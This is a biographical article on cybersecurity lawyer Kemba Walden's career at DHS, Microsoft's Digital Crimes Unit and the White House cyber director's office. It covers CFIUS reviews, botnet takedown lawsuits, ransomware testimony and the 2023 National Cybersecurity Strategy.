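# Kemba Walden: Her Career in Cybersecurity Law, at Microsoft and at the White House

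## Who is Kemba Walden, and what did she do at the Department of Homeland Security?

Kemba Eneas Walden is an American lawyer who specializes in cybersecurity and national security. In 2022 she became the first principal deputy at the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that Congress created in 2021 to advise the president on cybersecurity policy and strategy. She was its acting director from February to November 2023, and was the first woman and the first Black person to lead it, as Nextgov/FCW noted in *Exit interview* (2024). Earlier she spent almost ten years at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the US department responsible for border, transport, infrastructure and civilian cyber security, and three years at Microsoft. Since January 2024 she has been president of the Paladin Global Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, and she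 has recently written about AI as well as cybersecurity.

Walden came to cybersecurity from trade law and foreign-investment review, without having had a career in engineering. Much of the field is legal work. Banks, electric utilities and state election offices run their own systems, so a federal agency that wants to help protect them usually needs their agreement first. Walden spent a good part of her time at DHS negotiating agreements like these. She told Nextgov/FCW that she was "a good story for somebody with different skills" who wants to have an effect in the field.

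A biography posted by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) is the fullest dated record of her career. Its job list still contains links from the LinkedIn profile it was based on, so the dates up to 2022 in the table below are Walden's own account. Other sources support the general outline. The World Economic Forum lists the same two law firms and the Commerce Department among her employers, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Kemba Walden* gives the same months for her time as acting director.

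| Dates | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2002 – Aug 2003 | Law clerk to Judge Carl E. Stewart | US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit |
| Sep 2003 – May 2005 | Litigation associate | Mayer Brown |
| May 2005 – Oct 2006 | Staff attorney, Import Administration | Department of Commerce |
| 2006 – Jun 2009 | International trade associate | Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman |
| Jul 2009 – Oct 2011 | Acting director, transportation and cargo security policy | DHS |
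| Oct 2011 – Feb 2016 | Attorney-advisor, foreign investment | DHS |
| Jul 2015 – Oct 2015 | Deputy managing counsel | DHS |
| Feb 2016 – Mar 2019 | Attorney-advisor, cybersecurity | DHS |
| Apr 2019 – Nov 2020 | Senior counsel, Cyber and Democracy | Microsoft |
| Nov 2020 – Jun 2022 | Senior attorney, then assistant general counsel, Digital Crimes Unit | Microsoft |
| From Feb 2022 | Member, Cyber Safety Review Board | DHS (alongside her main job) |
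| Jun 2022 – Feb 2023 | Principal deputy national cyber director | ONCD |
| Feb 2023 – Nov 2023 | Acting national cyber director | ONCD |
| Jan 2024 – present | President | Paladin Global Institute |

A few terms recur throughout Walden's career. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, finance and hospitals whose failure would seriously harm the country. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of DHS that helps protect that infrastructure and the networks of civilian federal agencies. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. A botnet is a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. In *The growing threat of ransomware*, her written testimony to a House subcommittee, Walden (2021) said that botnets range from a few hundred machines to tens of millions.

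### Training and early practice

Walden holds a bachelor's degree from Hampton University, a master's in public affairs from Princeton and a law degree from Georgetown, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Senior Leadership* (2022). She first worked in international development, which took her to Mali, Switzerland, the Bahamas and Georgia, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Kemba Walden*. She was working in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, in the 1990s. She went to law school planning to work on macroeconomic questions.

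After a year's clerkship with Judge Stewart and less than two years of litigation at Mayer Brown, Walden joined the Commerce Department in 2005 as a staff attorney for its Import Administration. That agency administered part of US antidumping law, under which the government puts extra duties on goods that foreign firms sell in America at unfairly low prices. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 26 World Trade Organization cases over American antidumping practice and found that most of the issues in them concerned the Import Administration's discretionary methods. Walden then practiced trade law privately at Pillsbury until June 2009. None of this work was in cybersecurity, but four years of dealing with foreign companies and the federal agencies with discretion over them was fairly good preparation for reviewing foreign investment.

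### From cargo policy to the general counsel's office

By her own dates, Walden worked at DHS for nine years and nine months, which biographies usually describe as "a decade". She spent the first two years and four months in a policy post, as acting director for transportation and cargo security policy. When she summarized her DHS career for Congress in 2021, she left out that post and mentioned only her "several attorney roles".

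The job existed because DHS splits this work among its agencies. According to *Homeland Security* (Berrick, 2009), a statement to a Senate committee from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, the Transportation Security Administration secures every mode of transport, Customs and Border Protection is responsible for cargo containers, and the Coast Guard protects the maritime environment. A container that arrives by ship and leaves by rail can involve all three agencies. Federal law therefore provides for an Office of Cargo Security Policy, whose director coordinates the department's cargo policies and consults industry and other agencies on standards. The director reports to the assistant secretary for policy, according to the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *6 USC 239*. Walden's title was slightly broader than the statutory one, but it suggests that she also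 worked on the policy side of the department, outside the legal office.

Her later DHS posts, from October 2011 on, were almost certainly in the Office of the General Counsel, although ODNI's biography does not name the office. In September 2008, DHS's *Office of the General Counsel* defined the office as comprising all the department's lawyers, more than 1,750 of them, which would include any attorney-advisor. DHS's *Office of the Secretary* still described it in January 2019 as bringing together attorneys from throughout the department.

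It is less certain which division she worked in. She probably started as a DHS lawyer in the Operations and Enforcement division, since it handled foreign-investment reviews in 2008. During her cybersecurity years she most likely worked in the National Protection and Programs Law Division, which advised CISA's predecessor by 2016, according to a later version of DHS's *Office of the General Counsel*. Her four months as deputy managing counsel in 2015 are harder to place, because they overlap with her foreign-investment post and the biographies from Georgetown University and Paladin do not mention them.

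### Reviewing foreign investment

From 2011 to 2016, Walden worked on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The U.S. Department of the Treasury chairs the committee and lists eight other members, including DHS and the departments of Justice, Defense, State, Commerce and Energy.

A case normally begins when the companies in a deal file a notice with the committee. The member agencies then assess how the deal would affect national security, including critical infrastructure and technologies that matter for defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, the case moves to a 45-day investigation if the committee finds an unmitigated threat, if a foreign government controls the transaction, or if the deal would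 put critical infrastructure under foreign control. If conditions could remove the danger, the committee can negotiate them with the companies or impose them. If not, the decision goes to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, the president may suspend or block the deal if no other law applies and there is "credible evidence" of a threat to national security. Few cases reach the president. The committee approves most filings with no special requirements, according to JD Supra's *Mitigating National Security Threats in Commercial Transactions*.

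This is the current process. Congress revised it in 2018, two years after Walden moved to other work, so some details were different when she worked on it.

Walden was lead attorney for the official who held DHS's seat on the committee. DHS works with utilities, banks and telephone companies on their security, so it can offer some insight that the Treasury cannot into what a hostile owner could do from inside one of them. Its lawyers then have to address those risks in terms that bind a company, and the biographies credit Walden with negotiating "risk mitigation" and "national security" agreements.

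CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, and her biographies name none that she handled, so this example is invented. A foreign manufacturer wants to buy an American company whose software helps run a regional power grid. Even if the manufacturer is honest, its home government could press it for the grid's network plans. DHS might ask for an agreement with three typical terms: only US citizens administer the software, the grid's data stay on a computer system separate from the parent company's, and the American staff work from separate offices. The sale goes ahead, and a lead agency monitors compliance afterwards. If the company breaks the terms, the U.S. Department of the Treasury can investigate, work with it on a remedy and, where warranted, take enforcement action.

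The weak point is monitoring, which takes people and can go on for many years. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* reviewed agreements made between 2000 and 2022 and concluded that the member agencies needed to coordinate their staffing regularly to enforce the terms effectively.

Paladin also describes Walden as an attorney for Team Telecom, a related group that the Justice Department chairs. It reviews applications and licenses before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator. According to the Department of Justice's *Team Telecom*, the group can advise the FCC to grant a license, grant it with conditions, deny it, or revoke it. An executive order formalized the group only in 2020, after Walden had left DHS, so she would have known it as a less formal arrangement.

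One of its cases shows how such conditions can fail. In 2007 China Telecom gave the US government a letter of assurances. Among other things, it promised to take all practicable measures against unauthorized access to US records and to tell the Justice Department, the FBI and DHS about material changes. Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom’s Authorizations* reports that the agencies later found breaches of at least two of the letter's five provisions and recommended that the FCC revoke the company's authorizations. They judged that further conditions would not help, partly because the company had given them inaccurate statements. The letter predates Walden's time at DHS by two years, and nothing on record connects her with the case.

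Before she turned to cybersecurity, Walden also worked on constitutional issues in border searches that involved technology. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, but American courts have long allowed officers to search travelers' belongings at the border without one. That rule developed around luggage, whereas a phone or laptop can hold years of private messages, medical details and confidential business files. Lawyers disagree over whether officers should need specific suspicion to search one. ODNI mentions this work in a single clause and doesn't say what she advised.

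### Cybersecurity law and elections

In February 2016, Walden became a cybersecurity attorney for the National Protection and Programs Directorate (NPPD), the part of DHS that then led federal work on protecting physical and computer infrastructure. Congress turned NPPD into CISA in November 2018, four months before she left. She spent most of her three years at the agency while it was still NPPD, although biographies tend to put CISA first.

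NPPD mostly offered help that others were free to refuse. Before a utility, for example, lets a federal team examine its network or shares data about an intrusion, it will want to know what the government may look at, how long it will keep the material and which other agencies will see it. An information-sharing agreement settles these points in advance. It also covers data protection, since network records often contain information about customers and employees. The NPPD law division advised on these agreements, on data protection and on the Privacy Act, which governs how federal agencies handle personal records.

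At DHS, Walden negotiated data-protection and information-sharing agreements and supported the department's work with the financial, energy and election sectors. Aspen Digital's *Kemba Walden* lists the same three sectors. Neither biography names a particular agreement or describes the results of one, so her achievements are harder to establish than her duties.

Elections are the best documented part of the job. In January 2017, when she had been in the post for almost a year, the secretary of homeland security designated election systems as critical infrastructure. His directive, which DHS (2019) released under the Freedom of Information Act, made NPPD the lead federal agency for those systems. State and local officials remained in charge of elections, which they run in thousands of jurisdictions, as Masterson (2018) told the Senate Rules Committee when he testified for DHS. The department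 could offer them only voluntary assistance, like the help it already gave banks and electric utilities.

The arrangement did not settle who in a state has the right to invite the federal government in. A symposium on April 12, 2018 explored the question with a mock trial, described in William & Mary Law School's *Election Law Program hosts symposium on the role of courts*. In the fictional state of "Flichigan", a hacker had altered the registrations of about a hundred voters in one county. The county registrar asked DHS for a security audit. The secretary of state, wary of federal meddling and of exposing the data to more risk, refused to let DHS in, and the registrar sued to force him to. The mock judges ruled for the state, two to one. The majority held that security decisions should be made centrally, and one of them said a local official would have to show "extraordinary need" to bring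 a federal agency into a state-owned system. The dissenting judge thought that a duty to maintain voter records implied a duty to secure them.

After the trial, in which she had no part, Walden spoke for DHS on a panel about election security and the courts. The law school's account is a useful independent record of her work in this area. She returned to the school in early 2020 to teach a course called The Law of Election Security.

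She was also the primary cybersecurity legal adviser to the Elections Task Force, later the Elections Security Initiative. Sources disagree about when she held this role. Georgetown University places it "after DHS", while ODNI's biography describes her as devoting her energy to it "upon her departure". ODNI's phrase probably refers to her last period at DHS, because the task force was part of the department and her job list shows her leaving DHS in March 2019 and joining Microsoft in April. At Microsoft, she became legal counsel to the Defending Democracy Program for the 2020 election.

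## What did she do at Microsoft against ransomware and botnets?

Walden spent her first year and a half at Microsoft as senior counsel for Cyber and Democracy, advising the Defending Democracy Program. In November 2020 she moved to the Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), a team of lawyers, investigators and engineers that has worked since 2008 to disrupt cybercrime, often by suing the people behind it. She became assistant general counsel there in January 2021 and left for the White House the next year. According to ODNI, she also taught at Georgetown from August 2019 and at the University of California, Berkeley, in the second half of 2020.

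Her main job at the DCU was to run its Ransomware Analysis and Disruption Program. Inside Cybersecurity's *Microsoft and DHS veteran Walden joins National Cyber Director office* and ODNI both credit her with launching it. Walden told Congress that Microsoft launched the program in 2020, so she must have started it within about two months of joining the unit. The program aimed to make ransomware less profitable and harder to deploy by targeting the servers and payment systems criminals depend on and keeping criminals from using Microsoft's products in attacks.

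Her biographies do not credit her with any particular lawsuit. The DCU had been suing botnet operators for ten years when she arrived, and its legal method was well established.

### How the unit disrupts a botnet

The operator of a botnet controls it through command-and-control servers. Each infected computer contacts these servers for instructions, using a domain name or IP address written into the malware. If the computers can no longer reach the servers, the operator loses control of them. The operator may be anonymous and abroad, but often rents the servers and domain names from ordinary American companies, and a US court can give those companies orders.

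In *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (2023), Hogan-Burney, who managed the DCU, and Ramsey, a cybercrime litigator, describe how a case proceeds. Investigators first map the botnet's domains and IP addresses as fully as they can, because any server they miss could give the operator a way back in. Microsoft then sues, often naming the defendants only as "John Does", and asks for a temporary restraining order. It usually asks *ex parte*, meaning that the judge hears only Microsoft's side at first, because the operator could otherwise move the botnet before the order took effect.

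To sue, Microsoft has to show that it was wronged itself. *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021) lists the claims it has used, including violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal anti-hacking law), trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property), unjust enrichment, and infringement of trademark and copyright. The trademark argument is roughly that malware turns Windows into a criminal's tool while Windows still carries Microsoft's name. Microsoft combined several such claims against the Necurs botnet, which had infected at least nine million computers, according to Law Street Media's *Microsoft Sues Malware Operators for Trademark Infringement*.

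The court's order then goes to the companies whose equipment the botnet uses. In the Trickbot case of October 2020, the judge ordered data centers and hosting providers in six states to block traffic to the IP addresses on Microsoft's list and to disable the servers behind them. Microsoft could add new addresses as the hackers moved. When an order covers domain names, the companies that administer the domains transfer them to Microsoft, which redirects them to a "sinkhole", a server it controls. The infected computers keep connecting but receive no instructions. Microsoft can see from these connections where the computers are, so internet providers can find the owners and help them remove the malware.

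The defendants learn of the suit only after the court issues its first order. *Amadey-StealC* (2026), Microsoft's public notice in a recent case, shows how quickly such a suit can move. Microsoft filed on June 10, 2026 and asked the court to seal the case. It got a restraining order the next day, published the notice on June 24, and had a preliminary injunction by July 7. The notice gave the defendants 21 days to respond.

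Defendants in Microsoft's botnet suits often don't appear in court. In the Necurs case, Microsoft served the defendants by email and through a website, none of them appeared, and the court found the company entitled to a permanent injunction, according to Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*. Judges have been receptive to these suits. When the Justice Department sought a similar order against the Bugat/Dridex botnet, it told the court that Microsoft had won injunctive relief in every civil botnet case the department cited.

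A Virginia federal court issued the Trickbot order on October 6, 2020, as Fortune (2020) reported, about a month before Walden joined the DCU, so she should not get credit for it. Experts saw Trickbot as a major threat to that year's presidential election, and she was then advising Microsoft's election program, so a connection is possible, but no source reports one.

### The ZLoader case

The DCU acted against ZLoader in April 2022, while she worked there. ZLoader began as malware for stealing bank logins. Its operators later rented it out to deliver other criminals' software, including Ryuk, ransomware known for its use against hospitals.

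Microsoft obtained an order from a federal court in Georgia that gave it control of 65 domains. Those alone would not have been enough, because ZLoader contained a domain generation algorithm, a formula that produces a long series of new domain names. If the built-in domains stop working, infected computers try the generated ones, and the operator needs to register only one of them to regain control. Investigators could extract the formula from the malware and work out the same names, so the order also covered 319 generated domains that were already registered. Microsoft also worked to block future registrations.

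Microsoft named one suspect, Denis Malikov of Simferopol in Crimea, as a creator of a component that the botnet used to distribute ransomware, and referred the case to law enforcement. Several security firms, including ESET and Palo Alto Networks, helped investigate, and information-sharing groups for banks and hospitals supplied evidence. Walden led the unit's ransomware program at the time, so she may well have worked on the case, but Microsoft did not mention her when it announced the action.

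Microsoft said at the outset that it expected the gang to try to revive ZLoader. According to Zscaler's *Technical Analysis of Zloader Updates* (2025), the malware returned in September 2023 after a gap of almost two years, with a stealthier approach and a changed domain generation algorithm. The court order came only 17 months before the return, so ZLoader may have gone quiet before Microsoft acted, and it is hard to say how much of the pause the lawsuit caused.

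### How much do takedowns achieve?

ZLoader's return is fairly typical. *Civil Takedowns*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes such disruptions as "generally temporary" and notes that only a few rich companies attempt them. The company that sues bears the legal and technical costs, while others get most of the benefit. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey concede that some botnets survive, but they cite Rustock as one that Microsoft shut down for good. They argue that even a partial success forces criminals to spend money on rebuilding and protects some victims in the meantime. That seems right, though they give no measure of how much harm the suits prevent.

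Lubin and Marinotti, who are law professors, think Microsoft uses temporary remedies to get permanent results from judges who hear only one side and can't check a long list of IP addresses. Courts have required Microsoft to post bonds of only $50,000 to $250,000 against wrongful damage. In 2014, an action against a botnet of 18,000 machines cut off service to nearly five million innocent subdomains, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Lubin and Marinotti want Congress to write specific tests for these cases and let courts appoint independent experts.

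Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that judges handle complicated technical evidence all the time, that the defendants are free to appear, and that the 2014 outage was a brief mistake in carrying out the order, which led Microsoft to change its planning. The Necurs case helps them on one point because it ended in a final judgment, but it doesn't really answer the worry about untested evidence. A defendant who faces arrest is unlikely to come to court to correct Microsoft's list, and an innocent customer of a hosting company may not know about the case.

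### Her testimony to Congress

On July 20, 2021, Walden testified for Microsoft before the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Two months earlier, ransomware had led to the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel.

Her written statement described ransomware as a business with a division of labor. Developers write the malware and run the payment sites. They recruit "affiliates", who break into victims' networks and need little technical skill. Developers typically take 20 to 30 percent of a ransom and affiliates take the rest. Before they set a price, the criminals may read the victim's accounts and insurance policies, and many now steal data as well as locking it, so they can also demand money for not publishing it. In one negotiation, criminals told a public school district that they had read its bank statements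 and that it was exaggerating its poverty.

The statement contained few figures on the scale of the problem, but Walden gave some aloud. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Stopping Digital Thieves* (2023), she said that ransomware had hit more than 2,400 organizations in the previous year, at a cost of nearly half a billion dollars, and that many more attacks probably went unreported. Official counts of losses are much lower. In *Written Testimony of Kemba Walden* (2024), prepared for a different House subcommittee, she cited FBI figures of 2,825 complaints and $59.6 million in losses for 2023. The FBI counts only losses that victims report to it, so neither number is a good measure of the total.

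Two other claims in the 2021 statement need caution. Walden cited a Microsoft estimate that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, would have prevented more than 99 percent of all cyberattacks. That can hardly be literally true, because she also listed unpatched software as a common way in, and a second login step does not fix software flaws. She also said that ransomware had hit EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, but the newspaper column she cited is apparently about a man who lost a business he had spent 24 years building.

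She mainly asked for more disruption, because arrests are difficult when criminals live in countries that protect them. She wanted governments and companies to concentrate on two weak points. One was the infrastructure that criminals use to negotiate with victims and publish stolen data. The other was the exchanges and similar services where people convert ordinary money into cryptocurrency and back. She also asked for better information sharing, faster legal cooperation between countries, and government guidance on what small organizations should do first. Her model was the January 2021 takedown of the Emotet botnet, in which police from eight countries worked with private researchers, although Emotet was active again before the end of that year.

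Walden went further under questioning. When the subcommittee's chair, Diana DeGette, asked whether Congress should mandate basic security measures, Walden first said that it should "encourage" them, then agreed that it should require them. She also proposed a fund to help victims pay for recovery, and asked Congress to settle which financial regulator had authority over cryptocurrency. She said the crime had become so easy that she could take it up herself, though she hadn't coded since 1985.

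### The Ransomware Task Force

Some of these ideas came from the Ransomware Task Force, a coalition convened by the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. It published its recommendations in April 2021. Some biographies of Walden wrongly call it a White House body. The groups are easy to confuse because the government set up its own interagency ransomware task force that year, and the Justice Department had another.

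Walden co-chaired the group on disruption, one of four working groups. Microsoft staff took part in all four. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, testified beside her in July 2021 and described the main recommendations:

- The White House should coordinate the government's response, through the National Security Council.
- Organizations should have to report a ransom payment before they make it.
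- Governments should extend existing rules against money laundering to more of the cryptocurrency business.
- Local governments, and companies that run other organizations' computer systems, should have to meet basic security standards.
- A response fund should help victims avoid paying.
- The government should clarify which defensive measures private companies may lawfully take.

The report was a joint product, and the hearing record does not show which of these Walden drafted or argued for. She was still a co-chair in April 2024, when she told Congress that governments and companies had carried out about half of the recommendations.

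### Should governments ban ransom payments?

The task force could not agree on whether to ban ransom payments. Reiner said this was the only question on which it made no specific recommendation. Members wanted less money to reach criminals, but they thought an immediate ban would be bad policy and listed steps that should come first.

Walden's position has been close to this throughout. In 2021 she advised victims not to pay, but said she could understand those who did. In April 2024, Representative Maxine Waters asked her whether Congress should ban payments with limited exceptions. CyberScoop's *Ex-White House cyber official says ransomware payment ban is a ways off* reports that she called a ban "the North Star" but said the economy was not yet resilient enough for one. She did not ask for a ban in her written testimony, and the accounts that say she advocated a full ban at the hearing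 leave out this reservation.

The case for banning ransom payments is that ransomware exists because it is profitable. Paying may be sensible for each victim, since a ransom can cost less than weeks of lost business, but the money makes the next attack more attractive. A ban that applied to everyone could end this, and victims could truthfully tell the criminals that the law forbade payment.

Walden objected that a ban on ransom payments would first hurt victims such as rural hospitals. She expected attacks to continue, and a hospital that could neither pay nor restore its systems might go bankrupt. Waters raised the possibility that criminals would concentrate on critical infrastructure, where a shutdown is hardest to bear. A ban would also stop victims from paying to recover their data. Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant had told the 2021 hearing that many of his clients paid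 against his advice and got their data back, although he warned that criminals might still publish stolen files later.

Whether a ban on ransom payments would be worthwhile depends largely on how quickly criminals would give up. If they stopped within months, a ban might do more good than harm, especially with a fund to keep hospitals open. If victims paid in secret, the attacks would continue and the authorities would know less about them. Walden did not offer evidence on this, but she had reason to be cautious because the harm to small organizations would be immediate and the benefit uncertain. In a road map published in April 2024, the task force estimated that preparations would take several years.

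The Biden administration came to a similar view. It dropped its support for a ban on ransomware payments after becoming persuaded that a ban would backfire, according to PubKGroup's *Why White House Won’t Ban Ransomware Payments*. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said of a U.S. ban, "I don't see it happening," Reed reports in *CISA director says banning ransomware payments is off the table*.

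### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In February 2022, while still at Microsoft, Walden became one of the first members of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which DHS set up to study major cyber incidents and publish lessons from them. Its members were federal officials and private experts, and it could not compel companies to give evidence.

Its first review dealt with Log4j, free software that programmers use to record what a program does. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in it. An attacker could send a program a specially written line of text, and when Log4j recorded the text, it could fetch and run the attacker's code. Log4j was built into thousands of other products, and many organizations did not know they had it.

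DHS released the board's report on July 14, 2022, a few weeks after Walden moved to ONCD. The board called the Log4j flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. Its 19 recommendations included better inventories of software components and more support for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Walden was one of 15 members, and the report does not separate their contributions.

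The Cyber Safety Review Board later reviewed how hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service in 2023, and concluded that Microsoft, her former employer, could have prevented the intrusion. In *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, Smith (2024), the company's president, told Congress that its security work was partly a response to the board's report. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

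## What did she do at the Office of the National Cyber Director, and why was she not nominated to lead it?

Walden joined ONCD in June 2022 as its second-ranking official and led it from February 15 to November 17, 2023. In those nine months the office published a national cybersecurity strategy, a plan to carry it out and a strategy for the cybersecurity workforce. Its first director, Chris Inglis, and lawmakers from both parties wanted her to have the job permanently, but the White House chose someone else.

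### Why Congress created the office

In his first term, President Trump fired his top White House adviser on cyber policy and abolished the job. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan panel led by Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, later recommended a national cyber director. Congress created the post by law in 2021, partly to make it harder for a president to eliminate on a whim, according to Nakashima and Starks's *Personal debts said to scuttle nomination of Biden's acting cyber director*, a Washington Post report. The Senate must confirm the director.

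The Biden administration may not have wanted the office. Axios' *White House quiet on national cyber director choice, senator says* mentions reports from the time that the administration would have preferred to run cyber policy from the National Security Council (NSC), the president's national security staff. The law allowed the office up to 75 employees but gave it no money, and Congress did not provide $21 million until later in 2021. By March 2023 the office had about 80 people, Walden said at the launch event transcribed in CSIS's *The Biden-Harris Administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy*.

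The director coordinates other agencies' work but does not run their operations. "We are not an operational office," Walden told a House subcommittee on March 23, 2023 (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *Unpacking the White House National Cybersecurity Strategy*, 2023). ONCD had to work through the departments and needed "mostly consensus" to get anything done. It could draft strategy, track whether agencies met their deadlines, and work with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, on agency spending.

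The NSC had its own senior cyber official, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser. She described a White House chart that tracked which agencies already had legal authority to impose security requirements in each sector. The NSC led that effort, and Walden also credited Neuberger with leading sanctions against cryptocurrency exchanges. CISA dealt with companies more directly, for example by running the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, where private firms exchange information with the agency and each other.

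### From deputy to acting director

The White House announced Walden's appointment on May 10, 2022, along with those of two deputy directors, Neal Higgins from the CIA and Rob Knake, a cybersecurity policy specialist. According to Georgetown University's *Kemba Eneas*, she was principal deputy for eight months, helping Inglis lead the office and overseeing its growth.

Inglis had told the White House in about November 2022 that he would retire after delivering the national strategy. He left on February 15, 2023, and Walden took over that day, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. She was in Munich for security conferences at the time and visited BMW's headquarters to discuss cybersecurity, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Some later articles, including Nextgov/FCW's *White House announces new acting cyber director, as nominee awaits Senate vote* (2023), date her acting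 term from March, but reports from February show this is wrong.

### The National Cybersecurity Strategy

The White House released its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) on March 2, 2023, two weeks after she took over. It replaced a 2018 strategy and has five pillars: defending critical infrastructure, disrupting attackers, using market forces to improve security, investing in resilience, and working with other countries.

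The document calls for two general changes. The first is to move responsibility for security away from individuals, small businesses and local governments, toward the organizations best able to handle it, such as software makers and cloud providers. The second is to give organizations better reasons to invest for the long term. Walden said at the launch that even if the country perfected its current defenses, it would "at best be losing more slowly". She used the Colonial Pipeline attack to explain the first change. In her view, the problem had come down to a single vulnerability and a single engineer, so the responsibility was in the wrong place.

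Most of the credit for writing the strategy belongs to others. Neuberger said that Inglis had led its development, and Walden singled out Knake and another ONCD official, Harry Krejsa, among the staff who led the process. As principal deputy she must have had some influence on the drafts, but no source attributes a particular passage to her. Her documented role was to oversee the strategy's release, explain it in public and defend it before Congress. When Representative William Timmons asked why it had come out months later than expected, she said the process was deliberately bureaucratic, so that every department would see its own role in the document and be ready to carry it out.

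### Should software makers be liable for insecure products?

The most contentious proposal was the administration's plan to shift liability onto companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software", as quoted in Computing's *US announces far-reaching 5-point cybersecurity strategy*. Government Technology's *What Is the National Cybersecurity Strategy?* explains that vendors are largely shielded from legal claims over damage their products cause, even when those products are flawed. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Cybersecurity Strategy* lists the proposal among the objectives that were new or took existing policy in a new direction. It describes the responsible party as the "final assembler", the company that combines components into a finished product. With a flaw like the one in Log4j, that would be the company selling the product, not the volunteers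 who maintain the free component inside it.

Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling program that has the same default password in every copy, and an intruder uses that password to steal patient records. Today the hospital would probably bear the cost. Under the kind of law the administration had in mind, the hospital could try to recover the money from the vendor. Walden also wanted a "liability safe haven" that would give vendors some protection if they had built in security by following good development practices but a flaw got through anyway.

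The main argument for liability is about competition. Walden said that the market rewarded companies for being first to sell a product, when it should reward them for selling a secure one. Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, similarly said at the March hearing that companies that take time over security are at a disadvantage if careless ones face no consequences.

The main objection is that the threat of lawsuits could slow innovation. Every large program has flaws, so a company that could be sued over any of them might release fewer products or charge more, and small firms would struggle most with the legal costs. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, raised a broader concern, telling Walden that overregulation could stifle innovation. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's summary of the hearing, *Effective Implementation Is Crucial* (2023),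 also records members' questions about the balance between voluntary compliance and legal penalties.

The safe haven is a reasonable reply to this objection, but it depends on a standard that nobody had yet written. Developers would need to know in advance how to qualify. A standard that was too loose would protect the careless practices the administration wanted to end, and one that was too strict or vague would revive the worry about innovation. Walden and Neuberger didn't claim to have solved this. Asked at the launch why the administration had not acted by executive order, Walden said the change would take years and need help from Congress and software developers. Neuberger said it would have been premature to do more than call for the work.

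### Regulation, insurance and AI

The strategy also called for minimum security requirements across critical infrastructure. The administration had already begun to impose them after the Colonial attack, starting with pipelines, although Neuberger said it lacked the authority in a few sectors, such as education. Companies in other sectors complained of too many rules. Walden recalled one industry that had counted 150 regulations on the same issue. She wanted to "harmonize" the rules by raising the minimum where it was low and removing duplicate requirements, so that companies could spend more of their money on security and less on paperwork.

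At the hearing, Timmons asked whether the government should help businesses that had done everything they could and still fell victim to a foreign state. Walden said the administration was considering a federal backstop for cyber insurance, and compared it to flood insurance.

Mace asked her where AI fitted in. The strategy mentioned AI mainly as a source of complexity and risk. Walden said she divided the security problem into three parts: the data AI systems use, the computing power they need, and their algorithms. She said each part needed protection from misuse and could also help with security. For data, she was interested in cryptography that would let people analyze information without decrypting it. For computing power, she pointed to existing work on quantum computing and the supply chain for chips. She said much less about the algorithms.

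### The implementation plan and the budget guidance

"Writing the strategy was the easy part," Walden said at the launch. The administration published its implementation plan on July 13, 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Publishes the National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) confirms the date, though one Paladin biography says June. The plan assigns more than 65 initiatives to 18 lead agencies and sets a deadline for each initiative. The administration called publishing such a plan a "novel step", and doing so made it easier for outsiders to see which agency was late.

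These four initiatives from the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) show how the agencies divided the work. The plan gives deadlines in fiscal quarters, converted here to calendar dates.

| Initiative | Lead agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Look for ways to harmonize cybersecurity rules | ONCD | Oct–Dec 2023 |
| Promote technology that is secure by design | CISA | Jul–Sep 2024 |
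| Update a widely used framework for managing cyber risk | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Oct–Dec 2024 |
| Set security requirements across critical infrastructure | NSC | Jan–Mar 2025 |

The more ambitious ideas in the strategy became fairly modest tasks in the plan. It committed the government only to "explore approaches" to a long-term framework for software liability and to assess whether a federal response on insurance was needed. Other initiatives were more concrete. The FBI would disrupt ransomware groups, while CISA would offer training and technical help to likely targets such as hospitals and schools. The administration would also draft a law to give the Cyber Safety Review Board, on which Walden had served, a permanent legal basis and the powers it needed.

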